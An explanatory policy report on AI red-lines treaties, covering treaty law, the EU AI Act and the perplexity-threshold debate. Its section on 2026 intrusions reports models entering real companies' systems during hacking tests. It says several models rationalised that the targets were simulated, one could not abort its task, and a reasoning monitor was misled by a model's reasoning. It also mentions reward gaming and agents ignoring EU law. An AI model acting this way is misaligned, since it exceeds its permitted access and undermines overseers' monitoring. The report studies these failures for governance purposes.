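# Whether an international agreement on AI red lines can build on and enforce existing frameworks

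## Red lines, treaties and non-binding principles

In AI governance, a red line is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that the drafters consider too dangerous to permit. A use red line limits what people may do with an AI system. An example is a ban on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct. A behaviour red line limits what the system itself may do, even when a user instructs it otherwise. Examples are rules that an AI model must not copy itself or enter other people's computer systems without authorisation.

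Governments are already concerned about break-ins by AI models. In September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement about the most capable models. The 22 leaders who endorsed it noted that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

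Governments and companies have written many rules about AI, but most are national, regional or voluntary. In September 2025, a civil society campaign asked governments to turn such rules into an international agreement by the end of 2026.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Three organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign has since listed more than 300 individuals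 and 90 organisations.

The signatories include the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Senior staff of AI developers also signed as individuals, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. No government signed, so the signatures are evidence of support among experts and public figures but do not bind any state.

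The signatories want red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". They want the agreement to be operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. The campaign proposes three pillars for any future treaty:

- a clear list of prohibitions;
- robust verification mechanisms that are open to audit;
- an independent body, which the parties would establish, to oversee implementation.

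It also proposes enforcement at three levels. An international treaty would harmonise the rules, so a company could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would write the treaty into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and penalise violations. An international technical body, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop audit protocols and independently verify that AI systems comply.

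The campaign does not endorse a specific list of red lines. It gives examples, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The example closest to the rule on computer systems is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack. This ban is much narrower than the rule, since it would not cover a model that broke into a small firm's server.

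Leaving the list open makes it easier for people with different priorities to sign, but it also means that signing is not agreement to any particular rule. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk, including offensive cyber capabilities, came up at all its workshops. Agreement on these areas is a start, but drafters still have to agree on the wording of the rules.

It is not entirely clear what would meet the deadline. The Call demands an agreement with working enforcement, but the campaign's suggested timetable sets a more modest goal for the end of 2026. That goal is either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty. The treaty itself would come later.

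### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement by which states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties, intend to create legal rights and duties under international law. The basic rules for treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* likens a treaty to a contract in that it can be in force only for states that have consented to it. States usually give this consent in several steps.

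Negotiators first adopt a text. All participating states must agree to it, except at an international conference, where the default is a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

States then sign the treaty, but most large treaties make signature subject to ratification, so a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the treaty's duties. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that signed a treaty containing the rule against unauthorised entry would not yet have to police its AI developers, but it would struggle to defend a new programme to build models that break into foreign networks.

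Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval between signature and ratification gives the state time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary legislation. An international organisation such as the EU can take an equivalent step called formal confirmation. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

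Entry into force is a separate step. The treaty normally sets the condition itself, often a fixed number of ratifications, and some treaties require that certain kinds of state be among them. If the treaty sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before it enters into force. Drafters of a red lines treaty could require ratification by every country that is home to a leading AI developer. The treaty would then cover those developers from the day it took effect, but any one of those countries could block it by not ratifying.

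Once the treaty is in force for a state, that state is a party and must perform the treaty in good faith. It may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to do so (Vienna Convention, Articles 26 and 27). However, it may have attached a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for it. The Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Drafters who want a prohibition without exceptions should therefore expressly forbid reservations to it.

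These steps can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it entered into force only in January 1980. States can move faster by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or by starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols or annexes. They did the latter to protect the ozone layer, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which contains the specific obligations, in 1987. An essay on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests a framework convention as one possible form for AI red lines.

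### Why companies answer to national law

Private companies develop most of the advanced models, but a company cannot be a party to a treaty. A treaty therefore normally applies to companies through each party's national law.

Under the rule on computer systems, a state would promise the other parties that it will prohibit unauthorised entry by AI models. Its legislature would then oblige developers to design and test their models accordingly, and a regulator or court would penalise any developer that failed to do so. The model itself has no legal duties, so even a behaviour red line has to place its duty on a person or a company. If the legislature never acts, the state, rather than the developer, is in breach of the treaty.

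In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without a further statute, but a prohibition on companies usually still needs legislation to name a regulator and set penalties. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is EU legislation, so it applies directly to companies across the member states.

### Recommendations, declarations and company commitments

A non-binding instrument is a recommendation, declaration or code that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow it. It needs no ratification, so governments can agree on one at a single summit. A government that later ignores it may suffer politically but breaks no law.

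This difference is easy to overlook in arguments for red lines. The campaign points out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. The recommendation is good evidence of political agreement, but it places no legal duty on those states. The campaign also cites the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which is not binding, among its precedents for binding rules.

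Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. States often choose the word "declaration" to avoid such obligations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the United Nations Treaty Collection notes that the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Provisions of a non-binding text can later become binding as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

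The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl, appears to be a political undertaking rather than a legally binding one. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They "commit" to measures including independent evaluation of models and incident reporting. But the text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, it qualifies several promises with phrases such as "where appropriate", and companies signed it alongside states.

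A company commitment is a public promise about safety that an AI developer makes without being legally required to. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A company can generally revise such a promise without any government's consent.

### What "build on" and "enforce" can mean

A treaty can build on an existing framework by copying the content of its rules. Drafters take a prohibition that states or companies already accept and write it into the treaty. They can strengthen weak wording, and later changes to the original do not affect the new text.

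Building on an existing framework can also mean referring to its text, for instance by adopting its definition of "authorisation". This keeps the two instruments consistent, but it can leave the treaty dependent on wording that somebody else controls. The danger is greatest with a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. If a treaty only required each developer to follow its own policy, a developer could change its duties by editing that policy.

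A third possibility is to use the framework's institutions. The campaign suggests that the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes could help with verification. For the rule on computer systems, the network's members might test whether models break into systems without permission. They would need a mandate, staff and access to the models, and a treaty that merely mentions the network would not provide any of these.

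Political statements rarely make clear which of these they mean. The leaders' call of September 2026 urged UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, and the word "mechanisms" suggests institutions. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised a common framework for evaluating models, "building on existing frameworks", and seem to have meant mainly standards and methods.

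"Enforce" is just as ambiguous:

- It can mean making a voluntary rule binding. A developer has promised that its models will not break into other people's systems, and the treaty obliges the developer's home state to make that promise a legal requirement.
- It can mean supervising national enforcement. The other parties, or an international body, examine whether each state's regulator actually inspects developers and acts on violations.
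- It can mean imposing consequences for a breach, such as a fine on a developer or the loss of treaty benefits for a state.

The campaign's proposals cover binding rules, international oversight and national penalties for companies, though an agreement can include any one of these without the others. None of the campaign's three levels of enforcement includes a consequence for a state that ratifies the treaty but does not enforce it against its developers, so drafters would have to add one.

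### The existing frameworks and the position in December 2026

The table below lists the main instruments an agreement could draw on. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies. Company executives signed the White House agreement in September 2026, and it focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

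| Instrument | Who is covered | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Yes | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States and organisations that become parties | Yes, for parties once it is in force | Each party, through its own law |
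| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO member states | No | Nobody |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Governments that endorse them | No | Nobody; the OECD monitors progress |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | Organisations that develop advanced AI | No | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 technology organisations | No | Each organisation for itself |
| White House agreement (2026) | Companies whose executives signed | No | Mainly the companies themselves |
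| Paris Declaration (2026) | Governments and companies that signed | No | Nobody |

Only the EU AI Act, a regional law, has both prohibitions that bind companies directly and authorities that can penalise them. The Council of Europe convention, the only treaty in the table, binds states that have ratified it or otherwise consented to be bound, once it is in force for them. Signature alone does not bind a state, although the campaign describes the convention's rules as binding on "signatories".

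As of December 2026, no international agreement of the kind the campaign requested exists. The leaders' September call is not binding, creates no UN agency and sets no technical thresholds, Hindustan Times reported. Neither the United States nor China signed it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants that framework in place in 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

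## Wording a red line so that a breach can be recognised

A regulator can enforce a ban on AI models breaking into people's computers only if the ban's wording specifies what counts as breaking in, whether accidents count, and who is responsible. The wording also determines whether the regulator can act before a developer releases a model or only after something has gone wrong.

### Why use and behaviour red lines need different controls

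A state can usually enforce a use red line by punishing people afterwards. If a city runs a social scoring scheme, investigators can find out who ordered it, and the penalty may deter other cities. Behaviour red lines are harder to enforce this way, because the model may act against the wishes of everyone involved, and a state cannot fine a model. The state therefore has to make the developer show, before release, that the model will not cross the line.

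The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, also expects prohibited uses to be penalised after the fact. For behaviours, it suggests combining design requirements with penalties, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

Use red lines and behaviour red lines can both apply to break-ins. A criminal who directs a model to attack a company is misusing a tool, which a use red line or an ordinary law against hacking covers. A behaviour red line is needed for break-ins that a model carries out without anyone asking it to.

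According to the essay, a good red line is clear, prohibits something obviously unacceptable, and applies the same way everywhere. One of the essay's examples is breaking into computer systems, on the grounds that this violates property rights, threatens privacy and national security, and undermines human control. Some of its other examples meet these criteria less well. Whether a model has given useful advice on weapons of mass destruction depends partly on what the user already knew, and defamation law differs from country to country.

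### Act, capability or outcome

Drafters can prohibit an act, a capability or an outcome. For computer systems, the act is unauthorised entry. Investigators can often establish this from the system's records, but only after it has happened.

The capability here is breaking into computer systems. Testers can measure it before release, which suits a preventive rule. However, security teams use the same capability to find weaknesses in systems whose owners have asked them to look, and a ban would deprive them of it.

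A red line could be defined by an outcome, such as a power cut or the loss of data. The public would recognise a breach at once, but the rule would not cover an intruder that only read confidential files.

Drafters must also choose between an absolute ban and a ban that applies unless safeguards exist. Developers' safety frameworks offer examples of the conditional kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they treat the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction as intolerable without sufficient safeguards. A conditional ban is reasonable for a capability that also has good uses. It makes little sense for a harmful act, since entering a hospital's network without permission is wrong however good the model's safeguards were.

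Drafters must also decide whether a breach requires a minimum level of harm. The World Economic Forum essay reserves red lines for severe harms, and the Global Call's example concerned only attacks on critical infrastructure. Such a threshold keeps trivial cases out of the treaty, but investigators would have to estimate the damage before they could say whether a breach had occurred, and developers would dispute the estimate. It seems better to treat every unauthorised entry as a breach and base the response on its seriousness.

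### Power-seeking and self-replication

Some behaviours are much easier to define than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's website, compares a ban on "power-seeking" with a ban on self-replication.

Suppose a treaty forbids AI systems from unduly increasing their power and influence. It is unclear whether giving a persuasive answer or requesting more computing power to finish a user's harmless task would count. The essay tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This is more specific, but "substantially" is still open to argument, and the definition might cover an agent that installs a useful program. The essay's alternative is to list special cases.

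Self-replication is identifiable because a copy of the model either exists on another machine or does not, and a developer can keep a record of the copies it has approved. The essay's definition is slightly too wide, though, because it includes a system "improving itself" without human approval. Improvement is a matter of degree, so drafters would do better to treat it separately.

For difficult terms, the essay recommends drawing two boundaries, one around what is definitely acceptable and one around what is definitely unacceptable. Case studies then narrow the grey area between them. Applied to computer systems, the method might start as follows:

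- Definitely acceptable: opening a public web page, or testing a system whose owner has agreed to the test.
- Definitely unacceptable: getting past the access controls of a system whose owner has agreed to nothing.
- Grey area: using a public service in a way that its terms forbid.

Unauthorised entry is therefore closer to self-replication than to power-seeking. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the word "authorisation".

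### Measurable limits: training compute

If drafters regulate a capability, they need a way to measure it. One proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. Inspectors may also be able to check it by monitoring chips.

A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same amount of compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, including models that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of those models.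 A lower threshold would cover more models but would also become outdated as training methods improved.

### Measurable limits: the perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts text. The model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text the model has not seen before, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Perfect prediction would score 0, so lower is better.

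OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, gives the company's internal figures. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came with models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

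Pachocki therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, placed this idea within a broader plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit, and the limits could move as safety techniques improved. The proposal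 is a conditional ban that uses perplexity as part of its threshold.

The proposal is not yet specific enough to enforce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The essay also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. The 30 November plan leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

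Pachocki acknowledges four problems with using perplexity as the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not capture improvements, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, made after the first stage of training (pretraining). Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near that floor small reductions in perplexity may bring larger gains in intelligence. OpenAI took its figures from a test on its own private code, so outsiders cannot currently reproduce them.

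Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that a limit based on perplexity has serious drawbacks. The main one is that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity.

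Kaplan compared perplexity with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure or rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working on site.

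Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to agree on subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, then make a sudden leap once it was relaxed. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because even a temporary delay gains time and a first standard can be improved.

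The pace of AI progress also makes a treaty harder to write. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one. States could easily need longer than five months to ratify a treaty, so any numerical threshold should go in an annex that the parties can amend quickly.

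Perplexity may well be a better proxy than compute, since it reflects improvements in training methods as well as the amount of compute used. But nobody can tell from a perplexity score whether a model will break into somebody else's system. In a treaty on specific behaviours, the best use of perplexity would be to identify models that need closer examination.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. An OpenAI test agent left its closed environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats this mainly as a failure of containment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

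Anthropic has published the most detailed account. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity.

All four incidents took place in tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a practice machine. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nobody had told the models which systems belonged to the exercise. The models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

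The models behaved differently, as Anthropic explained in a later assessment:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It nevertheless treated the company as part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the incident and strengthened this evidence, the model usually still went ahead. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
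- An internal research model first concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but in most replays it continued.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own or tried to conceal what they did.

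Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a fourth case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. A ban on only accidental connections would not cover this case.

### Who must prove what

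A behaviour red line could require the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous, or the developer to prove that it is safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* places the burden of proof on the developer, and says that developers of systems based on current language models probably cannot meet it.

The essay gives two reasons. The first is that the internal workings of these models are too opaque to support precise, high-confidence predictions of what they will do. The second is that such predictions, if they were possible, would probably show that the model would cross the line, because models learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely. Users also deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, so a low failure rate in ordinary tests is not enough.

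The 2026 incidents support this view. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of this severity. When Anthropic later recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, no developer could call such a result proof of compliance.

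The best reply is that a developer only has to show that the whole system, including the barriers around the model, makes a successful break-in sufficiently unlikely, not that the model would never try to break in. It could use a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The World Economic Forum essay calls formal proof the gold standard but accepts that other approaches are possible, and it recommends built-in safeguards in case the argument is wrong.

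This reply is convincing for tests inside a laboratory. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a regulator can check for an internet connection. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably blocked these behaviours.

The reply is weaker after release, because customers deliberately connect models to the internet and the developer has to rely on monitoring and the model's own behaviour. Monitoring can also fail. One set of Anthropic's monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

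Drafters therefore have to decide what happens if a developer cannot make an adequate case. The essay on the OECD's website compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is extremely unlikely to fail before starting it, even if the operator does not yet know how to build one that reliable. Under this approach, the developer could not release the model. States that will not accept that consequence should not write "proof" into the treaty, because their regulators would soon be approving models on weaker evidence.

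### Three draft wordings

The three wordings below are illustrations, not proposals from any government or company. One depends on what the model knew, one on what happened, and one on the developer's safeguards.

Knowledge version:

> An AI model must not knowingly enter a computer system without authorisation.

Result version:

> Developers and operators must ensure that no AI model under their control enters a computer system without authorisation. This duty applies during training, testing and use, whatever the model's instructions and however it classifies its surroundings.

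Safeguards version:

> No developer may test or release an AI model able to break into computer systems until it has shown the national regulator that its safeguards make unauthorised entry highly unlikely.

The table shows how each version would apply to the incidents, and to a dangerous model that has not yet entered anything.

| Situation | Knowledge version | Result version | Safeguards version |
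|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration error connects a test to the internet | Breach only if the model knew | Breach | Breach, unless the regulator had accepted the safeguards |
| Testers tell the model that it is in a simulation | Open to dispute | Breach | Same as above |
| The model treats a real company as part of the exercise | Probably no breach | Breach | Same as above |
| The model stops when it realises that the system is real | Probably no breach | Breach, since it had already entered | Same as above |
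| Testers deliberately give the model internet access | Depends on what the model knew | Breach | Depends on whether "developer" includes outside testers |
| A capable model without adequate safeguards has entered nothing | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the developer tests or releases it |

The knowledge version resembles ordinary criminal law, but it fits AI models poorly because it is hard to establish what a model believed. Anthropic had full access to its own models and records, yet it changed its account of the incidents within weeks and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. A foreign inspector would find this even harder. The knowledge version might also reward developers for telling every model that its surroundings are simulated.

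The result version makes a breach much easier to recognise. Investigators need to establish only that the model entered without permission from anyone entitled to give it. This version covers accidents and tests, and it leaves authorised security testing lawful.

The main problem with the wording is that "under their control" could describe several organisations at once, so it is unclear which is responsible. An outside partner had built the exercises in which Anthropic's models misbehaved, and a public institute ran the British test. The treaty should therefore state that the duty covers both whoever built the model and whoever runs it, including public bodies.

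A stronger objection is that the result version treats an honest mistake as a violation. Anthropic found its fourth incident by searching its own records, and heavy automatic penalties might discourage other developers from searching theirs. But drafters can separate the finding of a breach from the penalty. The result version also lets the regulator act only after an intrusion, so it cannot be the whole rule.

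The safeguards version fills this gap, because a missing or inadequate safety case is a breach even if nothing has happened. Under this version alone, however, an intrusion would not be a breach if the regulator had accepted a mistaken safety case, such as one that described a test environment as isolated when it was not. This version also needs a test for whether a model is "able to break into computer systems". A direct test of hacking ability would be more relevant than compute or perplexity, although either could help to select the models to test.

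A workable red line would combine the result version, as the prohibition, with the safeguards version, as a duty that applies beforehand. It would also need two definitions:

> "Authorisation" means permission for the particular system, given in advance by whoever is entitled to control access to it. Instructions from a developer, tester or user are not authorisation for another person's system. "Enter" means to get past an access control or exceed the access permitted. Opening a publicly available page is not entry.

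Under the definition of authorisation, a shared name could not make a real company part of an exercise. Under the definition of entry, some cases depend on the facts. During a training task, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a public chatbot service, according to TechCrunch as cited by InfoCom. The combined rule applies to training, so this would be a breach if the agent got past a restriction or exceeded the access the service allowed, but not if it used the service as any member of the public could.

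## What the EU AI Act already prohibits and who enforces it

Two parts of the EU AI Act matter most for a red lines treaty. Article 5 prohibits ten practices, nearly all of them things that people do with AI. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, the kind that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, and the European Commission can penalise developers that fail to do so. The chapter does not prohibit any particular behaviour.

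The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current text in a consolidated version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. Either can be a company or a public body.

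### The ten prohibitions

Every prohibition in Article 5 has conditions or exceptions that narrow it.

| Prohibited practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if the technique materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of distorted behaviour and significant harm |
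| Generating realistic sexual or intimate imagery of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Does not cover edits that leave the exposure and the sexual content unchanged; providers can avoid a breach through adequate safeguards, unless such imagery is the system's purpose |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Same rule on safeguards; national law may allow exceptions, for instance for police investigations |
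| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality; AI may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Building facial recognition databases from images on the internet or CCTV | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
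| Inferring people's emotions | Applies only in workplaces and education; medical and safety uses are lawful |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three permitted purposes, normally with prior approval |

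Some of these bans are narrower than their usual names suggest. A landlord who rejected a tenant because of a score based on unrelated social media posts would probably breach the ban on social scoring, but a lender that scored applicants on their repayment history normally would not. The Act also bars employers from using AI to infer how staff feel, but this ban does not cover shops that do the same to customers.

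The ban on live identification by police has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Any country that wants its police to use these exceptions must first provide for them in national law. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. States that support a red line in principle but want to protect their police powers will probably demand similar exceptions in a treaty.

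### The new ban on sexual imagery

The two bans on sexual material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the spread of "nudification" applications had made an explicit prohibition urgent.

A provider breaches these bans by supplying a system in either of two situations:

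- Producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Safeguards can include removing harmful images from the training data, training the system to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or make this sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also respond when people get around the safeguards.

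A deployer breaches the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing such material, so accidental output is not a breach. The law also allows developers to build general image-generation capabilities.

This approach could be useful for a red lines treaty. A provider can breach the ban without wanting anyone to produce the material, because the rule depends on what the system readily does and how well the provider has guarded against it. But regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as "reasonable" and "adequate", and nobody yet knows how strictly they will interpret those words.

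The amendment also shows that governments can agree on a new prohibition fairly quickly. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned during negotiations that adding prohibited practices would reduce predictability and could delay the law. The legislators still added the bans within about five months. However, they were amending a law that already had an enforcement system, and the harm was already visible. A new treaty on risks that have not yet materialised would have neither advantage.

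### Why these are almost all use red lines

Article 5 mostly prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems, all of which are things people and organisations do. It has no rule against a model copying itself, resisting being switched off or entering a computer system without permission.

Two groups of bans come close to behaviour red lines. The rules on sexual material cover foreseeable output that the provider did not intend. The rules on manipulation and vulnerable people apply to a system with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a harmful effect may be enough even without that objective.

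AI agents make the distinction harder to apply because they choose many of their own steps. Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026) describes a study by Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, which gave 12 popular models scenarios involving six provisions of the Act, including those on exploiting vulnerabilities and inferring emotions. Aithos found that agents ignored EU law to achieve their goals, though scenario tests do not measure how often this happens in practice. If an employer asks an agent to improve productivity and the agent decides to analyse staff moods, it is unclear whether the employer has used AI "to infer emotions". A behaviour red line would avoid this question by requiring the provider to prevent the conduct, whoever initiated it.

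### Duties for the most capable models

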